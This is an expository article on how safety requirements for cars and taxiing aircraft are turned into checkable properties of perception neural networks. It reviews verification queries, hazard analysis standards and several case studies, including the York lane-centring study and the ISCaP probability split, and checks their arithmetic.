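# Deriving properties of neural networks from the safety requirements of the systems that use them

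## From a safety goal to a checkable property of a network

Many cars, aircraft and robots now contain neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of numerical parameters that engineers set by training on example data instead of writing rules. In a car, such a network typically turns a camera image into a list of objects and their positions. The car's safety requirements are about how the whole vehicle behaves in the world. For example, it must stay in its lane and stop when somebody crosses the road. These are *system-level requirements*. A *network-level property* is a statement about a network's inputs and outputs alone, which engineers can test or prove without the rest of the car. Researchers in safety engineering, control theory and machine learning have tried to derive network-level properties from system-level requirements, mostly for road vehicles and taxiing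 aircraft. Without such a derivation, even a flawless proof about the network does not show that the car is safe.

### The loop around the network

A driving system repeats the same cycle many times a second. A sensor, such as a camera, takes a reading of the world. The perception network turns the reading into a description of the surroundings, for instance a box around each pedestrian. A tracker links the boxes across readings into paths and can bridge short gaps in them. A planner then picks a route through the scene, a controller converts the route into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the vehicle moves. By the next reading, the scene has changed slightly, partly because of what the car has just done. A *frame* is one sensor reading together with the network's output for it.

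Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the cycle as a single equation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

The state x lists the relevant physical quantities, such as the car's position, speed and heading and its distance to the vehicle in front. The environment e represents influences on the image, such as lighting, fog and rain. Perception h maps the state and environment to an estimate. The controller g, which includes the planner, maps the estimate to a command, and the dynamics f give the next state. Perception covers everything from the lens to the list of objects, so the network is only part of it. In the simplest case, h(x, e) = N(s(x, e)), where s is the sensor and N is the network. A tracker complicates this a little because its output also depends on earlier frames.

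The system is safe if no run, from any permitted starting state and in any permitted environment, enters an unsafe state. For lane keeping, Miao and colleagues call a state unsafe when the car's distance from the lane's centre reaches half the lane's width.

TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images, shows how much e matters. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that its heading accuracy is 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. Designers therefore take responsibility only for an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, time of day and traffic, in which a system is designed to work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues,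 2024) distinguishes the ODD, which people describe in ordinary concepts, from the distribution of pixel values that reaches the network. For example, a new camera model changes the pixel values without changing the ODD.

A perception network produces a *false negative* when it outputs no box for a pedestrian who is present, and a *false positive* when it outputs a box where there is nobody. It can also put a box in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. False positives can be dangerous too. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that wrongly triggered automatic emergency braking can itself cause severe harm.

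### What a verifier can decide

A neural network verifier is a program that checks a network against a specification. The definition in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) has two parts, a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output. The query is whether every input that meets Φ produces an output that meets Ψ. For an image p, written as a vector of pixel values:

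for all p: Φ(p) ⟹ Ψ(N(p))

The verifier proves the statement, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Most current tools compute bounds on each layer's output from bounds on the previous layer's output. If the bounds on the last layer lie inside Ψ, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again on each.

The standard example is *local robustness*. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) defines a network N as locally robust around an image p if every image p′ within a small distance ε of p gets the same answer, N(p′) = N(p). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems from the annual verification competition that applies this property to German traffic signs. It has three networks, three photographs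 for each and five values of ε (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), which makes 45 queries with a limit of 480 seconds each. The smallest images measure 30 by 30 pixels in three colours, or 2,700 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3²⁷⁰⁰ possible images, a figure with almost 1,300 digits. That is too many to test individually, but a proof covers all of them.

Such a proof establishes less than the word "robust" suggests. Local robustness compares the network's answer on one image with its answer on a nearby image, without checking whether either is correct. A network that misses the pedestrian in p and in every image close to p therefore satisfies the property. Researchers usually start from images that the network classifies correctly, but this helps only for those images.

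The competition's object-detection problems are a little closer to driving. In one, a cut-down version of the detector YOLO receives an image of 52 by 52 pixels, and the property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object, with enough confidence, under every permitted disturbance. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and its queries range from changes in a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values, but these are also disturbances of given pictures. Alberti and colleagues explain that the field has stayed so close to robustness because, for inputs such as images, it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should actually do, while robustness always has a clear definition.

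A safety rule is easier to turn into a checkable property when the network's inputs are already physical quantities. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) studied a network that suggests motions for a car on a highway. Its 84 inputs include the car's own speed history, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the state of the road. The safety rule was that the network must never suggest a large sideways speed to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. A verifier could work on this rule directly because it already consists of an input condition and an output condition. For a network with four layers of 20 neurons, the highest suggested speed was 0.47 metres per second. For one with four layers of 25, trained on the same data, it was 2.11. The tool could not find the maximum for a still larger network, but it proved in about three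 hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second.

So a rule of the road can be translated into a provable property of a neural network. The translation was easy here for two reasons. First, the inputs had names like "vehicle on the left", which means that another component had already interpreted the scene, and the proof assumes it did so correctly. Second, someone chose the limit of 3 metres per second, which Cheng and colleagues do not derive from lane widths or reaction times.

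### Why "avoid pedestrians" is not a query

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry observed in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it should be straightforward to specify that a whole car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. They added that this property does not specify what any component that uses machine learning must do.

One difficulty is that the requirement mentions a pedestrian and a distance in metres, while the network's input is an array of brightness values. Nobody has a formula for the set of arrays that show a pedestrian, and nobody can work the set out from the physics of the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, note that such a sensor has no closed-form description. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an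 analysis of lane keeping, notes that engineers also may not know all the environmental parameters that affect the image, let alone how each one affects it.

Even if that problem were solved, it would still be unclear which outputs to forbid, because the harm an error causes depends on the rest of the car. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 13.9 metres per second, with a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead and a camera that delivers ten frames a second. If the controller brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.1 metres to stop. That leaves 17.9 metres, and the car travels 1.4 metres per frame, so it can still stop in time if the network misses the pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames. If a gentler controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance doubles to 24.1 metres and the network can miss only 4 frames. The same network making the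 same six consecutive misses would therefore cause a collision with the gentler controller but not with the first.

The running example in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) has the same structure. A controller keeps a pendulum within 45 degrees of upright as long as it receives the true angle and speed. A network that estimates both from noisy, coarse images will inevitably make errors, and the design goal is to limit the high-risk ones. Which errors are high-risk depends on the controller.

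In the braking example, the timing of the errors also matters. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in five of 100 frames. The car that brakes gently stops in time if the misses are scattered, but not if all five come at the start, even though the false negative rate is 5% in both cases. Abrecht and colleagues report that real detectors may detect an object only sporadically over a short video even though the images hardly change, and they warn that average error rates can hide weaknesses that matter for safety. A robustness query concerns a single pass through the network, whereas the requirement concerns every state along a drive, and each state depends on the network's earlier outputs.

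An alternative is to drop the network-level property and verify the entire loop. Seshia and colleagues leaned towards this because they thought the learned component might not need a formal specification, although an approximate one would help with testing. Verifying a whole loop is now possible in some cases. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the camera with a small learned image generator and analysed an emergency braking system through all its time steps. On a greyscale version, where the best earlier tool had left 38% of the starting states undecided, their procedure either proved safety or found a failure for every part of the state space. On a colour version it settled more than 80%. These results cover one manoeuvre, and they hold for the real car only so far as the generator matches the real camera. A separate specification for perception is also useful in practice because it lets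 one team train the network while another changes the controller.

### How ordinary software gets its specifications

For conventional programs, engineers have a well-tried way to get from a requirement to code. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. Each piece of code has a *precondition*, which must hold before it runs, and a *postcondition*, which then holds afterwards. If the postcondition of one module implies the precondition of the next, their proofs can be combined.

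Suppose a braking program receives a car's speed and the gap to the nearest obstacle. One module computes a stopping distance. Its precondition is that the speed is not negative and the brakes can deliver a stated deceleration. Its postcondition is that the result is at least the distance the car needs to stop, with an allowance for one cycle of delay. A second module guarantees a full brake command whenever the gap is less than or equal to this distance. Together with the physics of the car, these conditions imply that it will stop before the obstacle, provided that the gap is correct.

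Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* distinguishes requirements from specifications. A requirement is a relationship that people want to hold in the environment. A specification describes machine behaviour that is enough to bring that relationship about, and it may refer only to the parts of the environment that the machine shares. The braking program shares a speed and a gap, but a camera network shares pixel values and not the pedestrian they depict, so the network's specification cannot refer to the pedestrian.

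Rueß and Burton tried to extend the method to perception. They start from a set S of safe states and compute backwards through the controller. This gives the *weakest precondition*, the largest set of perception outputs for which the controller still keeps the car inside S. This set becomes the postcondition for perception. In the notation used here, f(x, g(h(x, e))) must lie in S for every x in S and every e in the ODD. For the braking program, this would mean that the reported gap may exceed the true gap by no more than the slack in the stopping distance. Later researchers developed such sets of tolerable outputs into "perception contracts".

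This is real progress on Ψ, the output half of the query, but it helps much less with Φ, the input half. Rueß and Burton note in a footnote that their precondition is stated in terms of the environment, and their postcondition in terms of the car's internal model of its surroundings. A verifier that has only the network cannot use the precondition "for every safe state x", because that condition doesn't constrain pixels.

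More diligent engineers could not have closed this gap. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that people can only partly capture a category such as "pedestrian" in rules and need examples as well. That is why developers turned to training. Abrecht and colleagues even count it as an advantage that neural networks need no explicit specification. But Salay and Czarnecki calculate that without one, only about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, still apply.

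Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot replace a specification, even though the data pair inputs with correct outputs. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite and not guaranteed to represent what the car will encounter. Dangerous situations are also often rare in the training set.

### Four blanks

A derived property for a perception network therefore has to look something like this:

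*For inputs in the set ___, the network may make errors of the kind ___ for at most ___ frames in a row, and longer runs may occur no more often than ___.*

For the gently braking car, the inputs would be all images, within the ODD, of a pedestrian in the car's path at 30 metres. The error would be a false negative, and the longest tolerable run would be 4 frames. The permitted frequency of runs of five or more misses depends on how many such encounters the car has and how many collisions its makers and regulators accept. The entries also depend on one another. With the harder brakes, the limit rises to 12 frames, and the permitted frequency then applies to runs of 13 or more. These longer runs are rarer for most detectors, so better brakes can make up for a worse network.

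Local robustness also fills all four blanks. The inputs are the images within ε of one photograph, the error is any change of label, and it must not occur in even a single frame. A verifier can check this property, but none of the five values of ε in the traffic sign problems comes from a car's speed, its brakes or an acceptable number of crashes.

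## How hazard analysis passes requirements down to a learned component

*Hazard analysis* is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and for the requirements that would prevent it. Engineers used it for brakes and flight computers long before cars contained neural networks. The analysis starts with requirements on the whole vehicle and turns each one into several requirements on its parts. Some of these apply to a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data.

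*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) gives the condition for a sound step down, which goes back to work by Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions D about the surroundings hold and the component meets its specification S, the system meets its requirement R. For example, R might be that the car stops before a crossing, and S that the detector finds pedestrians 50 metres away. D then includes the car's top speed and the grip of the road. On ice, the assumption about grip fails, so the car can slide over the crossing even if the detector meets S.

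### Faults, insufficiencies and unsafe commands

The car standard ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by faults, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers list the hazardous events a function could cause and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Engineers also set a safety goal for each hazard and break it down into requirements on the parts.

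Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, in *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, worked through these steps for driverless parking in a garage. Avoiding collisions with objects received level A, with other vehicles B, and with people C. To break the last goal down, they asked what could go wrong when the system senses, plans or acts. Some of the answers are pure geometry. The narrowest lane is 2.75 metres wide and the widest permitted vehicle 2.50 metres, which leaves 12.5 centimetres on each side. The errors in locating the car and the object must together stay below that, or 6.25 centimetres each if they share it equally. (The calculation leaves nothing for imprecise steering.)

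The required sensor range also comes from a calculation, which assumes that an automated car and a human-driven car approach each other, each at 30 km/h. The automated car travels 4.2 metres before braking begins, and the human-driven car travels 14.2 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared adds a combined 8.7 metres, and a safety margin adds half a metre. The sensors therefore need a range of about 27.5 metres.

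For missed and invented objects, though, Schönemann and colleagues require only that the false positive and false negative rates depend on the ASIL, and they give no numbers. An integrity level sets how rigorously a team must work, and there is no standard way to convert ASIL C into a miss rate. Aviation has the same gap. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft engineers allocate failure probabilities to hardware but assign software a level of development rigour. That convention suits programs whose errors engineers can find and correct, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when it runs exactly as its developers intended.

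ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers this second kind of harm. Engineers look for *functional insufficiencies*, meaning limits on what the system can do when nothing is broken, and for the *triggering conditions* that expose them. A camera network that misses pedestrians against a low sun has an insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition. The analysis produces a list of these pairs and of measures against them, such as adding a second sensor or requiring the car to hand over control at sunset. The list helps engineers identify which inputs and errors matter for a network, but they can't determine from the list alone how many errors are acceptable.

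System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, starts from commands instead of broken or inadequate parts. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out why they might occur, and derive requirements that prevent them. An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For example, a car might release its brake while a pedestrian is still in the lane. One possible cause is that the detector lost the pedestrian for half a second, so the analysis produces a requirement limiting how long a gap in detection can last, although the limit itself has to be determined by other means. A list of component failures could easily miss this requirement.

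The method relies on a control structure that engineers can draw. Senczyszyn and colleagues applied it to a delivery drone whose single trained network maps observations to actions, with no separate planner or obstacle detector to analyse. They split the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and disturbed the drone's sensors, motors and surroundings in each phase. They identified a set of conditions in which the drone flew safely and suggested ways of retraining the network. They acknowledge that this offers no formal guarantee.

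### Guidance for learned parts

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends the car standards to machine learning. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary kind of standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. Hawkins (2025) describes its rules for deriving requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Every refined requirement must trace back either to a requirement or assumption of the wider system, or to a possible cause of poor performance. Developers must explain why the refined requirements are reasonable. If the component meets them for only some inputs, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

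AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety argument around one learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the first two, engineers write a requirement that would apply to the component whatever technology it used, then translate it into quantities that a machine learning team can measure, covering both general performance and robustness to changes in conditions. To check the translation, they either ask experts to review it or simulate a system whose component meets the new requirements and see whether the system behaves safely.

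Both documents require a justified link, but neither gives a formula for one. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the same university, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) conclude that AMLAS lacks detailed guidance on how to write clear requirements or show that they are traceable. A follow-up study tried to provide an example.

### The York lane-centring study

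Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, studied a car that keeps itself in the middle of a lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's distance from the lane's centre, and a controller steers.

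Shahbeigi and colleagues began with the usual templates for writing requirements. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) states a condition followed by a response, as in "When lane markings are visible, the detector shall send their positions to the tracker." This requirement is clear, but it omits how accurate the positions must be and how often the network may fail. FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in structured English with a formal meaning, has a template designed for deterministic components. They extended this template with slots for a context, a metric, a threshold, a number of inputs, a probability of failure and a confidence. These slots cover all four blanks in the sentence about permitted errors.

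The chain then runs from the car to the network:

| Level | Requirement | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Leaves the safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour | A risk budget based on earlier work |
| Perception | Sideways position error exceeds 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; failure probability 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour | Road and vehicle geometry; published component failure rates |
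| Perception | The tracker extrapolates old markings for at most 0.94 s | A limit on running without new detections |
| Network | Accuracy at least 0.889 | A model of error growth, then judgement |
| Network | Recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 | A search over combinations of errors |
| Network | Mean squared position error below "0.66 m" | Carried over from the perception limit |

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

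The upper half of the chain is plausible, and the problems begin with accuracy. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres still leaves 0.29 metres. The network may go at most 94 frames without a detection, which matches 0.94 seconds at 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers 44 metres. Shahbeigi and colleagues defer the full calculations to later work.

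#### From 143 frames to an accuracy

Errors tend to occur together in neighbouring frames because the images are nearly the same. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore assume that the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and they require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that the initial failure rate P must be below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

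The most natural reading of this model gives a wildly different answer. If a failure rate grows by 5% per frame for 143 frames, it ends up about 1,070 times as large. The initial rate would have to be below 5.6×10⁻¹³, or fewer than one error in a trillion frames. The published figure does come out if one multiplies together the probabilities of failing in each frame, with each probability 5% larger than the last:

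P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6×10⁻¹⁰

This gives P = 0.027. But the probabilities inside the product then pass 1 at the 76th frame and reach about 27 at the last, which is impossible. If each is capped at 1, the permitted initial rate rises to 0.243. With no growth, it would be 0.86, so a network that is wrong in six frames out of seven would pass.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on how errors persist from frame to frame, and the factor of 1.05 was assumed, not measured. The units also don't match, because the study applies 6×10⁻¹⁰ to one stretch of 143 frames, while the budgets above it are per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 consecutive stretches of that length. If each had that probability, the total would be about 1.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, some 300 times the budget for the whole perception component.

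Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889. They explain that other parts of the system can catch some errors and that they also took offline test results into account. Both are sensible considerations, but the study doesn't put a number on either, so this step is engineering judgement. It permits an error rate of 0.111, four times the 0.027 they had just derived. (The version of the model with capped probabilities would in fact allow this, but they don't offer that as the reason.)

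#### Recall, precision and squared error

The recall and precision requirements use the stricter figure again. False positives and false negatives together may occur in at most 0.027 of frames, and the network may report no marking, rightly or wrongly, in at most 0.798 of frames. The second limit is the 94th root of 6×10⁻¹⁰, which is correct if frames fail independently. The previous derivation instead assumes that one error makes others more likely.

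The final thresholds do not enforce the limit of 0.027 either. On a stretch of road where every frame contains markings, a network with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 can be wrong in 9.4% of cases. That rate would fall to 2.7% only if about 71% of frames contained no markings, which is unlikely on a highway. The two thresholds also make the accuracy requirement redundant, because any network that meets both has an accuracy of at least 0.906.

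The last requirement changes the meaning of the 0.66-metre limit. The perception component's error may not exceed 0.66 metres for too long, but the network's mean *squared* error must be less than 0.66 metres, although squared distances are measured in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, a network that places both markings 0.8 metres too far to the left in every frame passes, with a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres, but violates the perception requirement from 1.43 seconds onwards. A limit of 0.66 metres on the error itself would correspond to 0.44 square metres, and even then a limit on the mean would not rule out long runs of large errors.

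Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs will make a network fail every time, and that a failure probability is not useful for these cases. They say developers must eliminate these failures, and that the team must go back through the safety process if validation finds any reproducible failure. They also propose repeating the requirements in "partial operational domains", subsets of the ODD such as rain or sunshine, until these cover all the relevant conditions.

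### A pedestrian at a crossing

An earlier study from York and the car supplier Bosch, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), has fewer steps and simpler arithmetic. It starts from the requirement that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives three requirements for the detector. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, must not miss any of them in more than 1 of 5 frames, and must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

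The study gives 50 metres as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h on a damp road, with the car losing about 20 km/h per second, but at that rate the car needs only 25 metres. It stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without slowing down. The error is on the safe side, since the extra 25 metres give the car another 1.5 seconds at full speed, or 45 frames at the camera's 30 frames per second, to decide. Alternatively, it could brake half as hard. But the study doesn't present the extra distance as a margin, and a team that later corrected the figure to 25 metres might remove it without noticing that the detector and the brakes need time to respond.

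The rule allows 1 miss in 5 frames because the onboard computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last for a single frame. These reasons support tolerating isolated misses, but they do not explain why 1 in 5 is acceptable and 1 in 4 is not. The rule also does not specify whether it applies to every group of five frames or to the average. An average of 1 in 5 over the 45 extra frames would permit nine misses in a row, and the next component would not ignore a gap that long.

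Gauerhof and colleagues say only that they assessed 50 centimetres as a sufficient safety margin, so this too is a judgement. They also treat a pedestrian as close to the crossing if they are within one metre of it. If a pedestrian stands 80 centimetres away and the detector places them at 1.3 metres, the detector has met its requirement, but the car has no reason to stop.

They could not test the 1-in-5 rule because they had no pipeline that followed pedestrians from frame to frame. They measured the detector's log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false positive rates. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The second result matters more for a requirement about distant people, because they appear smaller in the image.

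### Stop signs and a composite score

In an example for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs the car meets in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers then work out how many of those frames need a detection for the car to respond safely, and from what distance. The resulting requirement is that the component must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

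This procedure is close to a real derivation. But Hawkins never gives the permissible number of misses, the number of signs, the car's speed or the number of detections it needs, so readers can't recompute the 95% or the 80 metres and can treat them only as illustrations. Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, suggest that the permissible number of misses could come from a comparison with a careful and competent human driver.

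Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres. At 30 frames per second, a 1% rate would allow a false detection of a stop sign about every three seconds, so the car is safe only if later components discard most of them.

Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with a single requirement that the network's mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs be at least 0.90. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, and a detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough. The score is popular with machine learning teams because it combines misses, false alarms and position errors, but for the same reason it can't guarantee that any one of them is low enough. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms and never finds the rest scores 0.90, but it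 misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement permits.

Hawkins acknowledges that the threshold needs validation. He and Paterson and colleagues say the engineers should show that a box overlap too poor for the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. But this would show only that the network requirement is no stricter than necessary. Safety requires the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres from its true position also fails the overlap test.

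### An aircraft example with more calculation

Pai's aircraft study shows how far arithmetic can take a team once somebody supplies the budget. The system warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Engineers allow the sign detector a failure probability of 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. It gets 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, then:

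P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

The failure probability stays below 2×10⁻⁴ as long as p is less than about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5×10⁻⁵, and calculates that checking it to the chosen tolerance takes at least 26,393 independent test images. Choosing the detection threshold still takes some judgement, since 5 or 7 detections would also have been possible, each with its own permitted miss rate.

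Pai admits that successive images from a taxiing aircraft are not independent, but argues that assuming independence may help to set the requirements, provided that engineers don't rely on it to verify them. This is only partly convincing. If the network detects a sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate. The per-image requirement gives developers a useful target, but the safety claim has to come from testing whole approaches to signs, which Pai also requires.

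### Why write the judgement down

Pai criticises the pedestrian-crossing study, among others, for giving only a limited explanation of how its numbers follow from safety objectives. A likely defence is that the usual alternative is no link at all. Developers would choose a network for its score on a public benchmark, without asking whether that score had anything to do with stopping at a crossing.

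Gauerhof and colleagues give two reasons for tracing each requirement. Tracing keeps the requirement connected to the dangerous events on the road, and it brings safety into the detailed work of collecting data and training. The second benefit became clear when they compared a public dataset with their requirements for training data. They found two problems that an overall accuracy figure would not have shown: most of the pedestrians were much nearer than 50 metres, and none of the recordings came from Britain, where the car was supposed to drive.

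Shahbeigi and Hawkins add that vague requirements have contributed to real accidents, including the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The lane-centring study labels the justification for each link so that other people can challenge it. That is a good reason to use the approach even where the numbers are wrong. For example, anyone can find the missing factor of two in the stopping distance because Gauerhof and colleagues wrote down the speed and the braking rate. But a figure such as 0.889 looks more exact than the reasoning behind it, and a later team may copy the figure alone.

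Manufacturers' current safety cases combine quantitative arguments for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest, according to *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how learned components perform in different driving situations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to draft candidate requirements from regulations, incident reports and engineering documents. Formal checks, test evidence and human reviewers would then establish which requirements are valid, and each requirement would stay linked to its tests.

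## Dividing an acceptable crash rate into error rates per frame

The York lane-centring study started from a failure budget per hour, but its units had changed by the time the calculation reached the network. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Every step is an inequality between probabilities, so a reader can follow a figure from the whole car down to a single frame.

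The acceptable crash rate has to come from another source. An EU regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Developers can use ISCaP to derive requirements for a network from such a rate. They can also use it in the other direction, to calculate an upper bound on the crash rate from measured error rates, as Salay and colleagues do in their worked case.

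### How ISCaP splits the probability

The calculation starts with the probability that a crash caused by misperception occurs at a randomly chosen moment of driving, where each frame counts as one moment. Salay and colleagues assume that everything else in the car works as designed.

They first split this probability by hazard. A *misperception pattern* is a set of frame sequences that contain a given kind and amount of perception error. A *hazardous misperception pattern* pairs one of these with a traffic scenario in which the errors would make the car do something dangerous. For example, the car is waiting to turn left, another car is approaching, and the detector misses it for long enough that the road looks clear. As long as the patterns don't overlap, their probabilities add up:

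P(crash) = P(crash outside every listed pattern) + Σᵢ P(crash in pattern i)

The first term is the *residual*. Each of the others is a product of three factors:

P(crash in pattern i) = P(scenario) × P(errors | scenario) × P(crash | scenario, errors)

The first factor is the car's exposure to the scenario, which depends mainly on roads and traffic. The last factor depends on the planner and the brakes. The network directly affects only the middle factor, so a team that retrains it can keep most of the safety case unchanged. The team must also show that the scenario cannot end in a misperception crash without the listed pattern of errors. One way is to simulate many random runs of the scenario and check that the pattern occurs in every crash.

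Detectors perform differently in rain, in low light and in crowded streets, so ISCaP splits the middle factor again:

P(errors | scenario) = Σⱼ P(errors | scenario, condition j) × P(condition j | scenario)

The frequency of rain could come from weather bureaus, and the mix of car colours from sales statistics. Salay and colleagues suggest identifying the conditions themselves with CV-HAZOP, a systematic search for things that can disturb computer vision.

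A final formula, the *linking expression*, converts the probability of an error sequence into the probability of an error in one frame. The network team then has to measure a *risk-aware metric*:

m = (test frames with the hazardous error) / (all test frames for that scenario and condition)

If the hazard is a stopped car ahead, only missing that car counts. Missing a parked car on the other side of the road does not affect the score, whereas recall or average precision would penalise both misses. This matters because many errors have little effect on driving. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors by the braking or steering they would demand, and 65% to 93% fell below the chosen thresholds. They recommend using such scores to find important failures, but not to replace tests of the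 whole driving loop.

### A stopped car ahead

The worked example runs PointPillars, a network that finds objects in the point clouds of a laser scanner (lidar), at ten frames a second. The test data come from KITTI, a set of recordings made around Karlsruhe in clear summer weather. The car drives towards a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. It starts to brake gently 34.7 metres away, so as to stop 4 metres short of the vehicle.

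Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that makes a collision unavoidable. It lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. A hand calculation gives almost the same result. When the interruption begins, the approaching car has slowed to 7.9 metres per second. If it loses the stopped car from its model of the road, it may accelerate at 3.02 metres per second squared. After 0.48 seconds it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. Its emergency braking is weak, at 2.86 metres per second squared, so it needs 15.4 metres to stop.

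At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is 5 frames. The tracker keeps a car in its model until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames, so the detector needs at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses to cause the crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues count any approach with 14 or more misses as hazardous, even if the misses are scattered. If each frame has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the linking expression is:

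P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55

They calculated this separately for normal scenes and for crowded scenes, which had more than ten objects within 40 metres. They used the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for each miss rate instead of the measured rate.

| | Normal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
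| Upper bound on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15×10⁻⁵ | 2.06×10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
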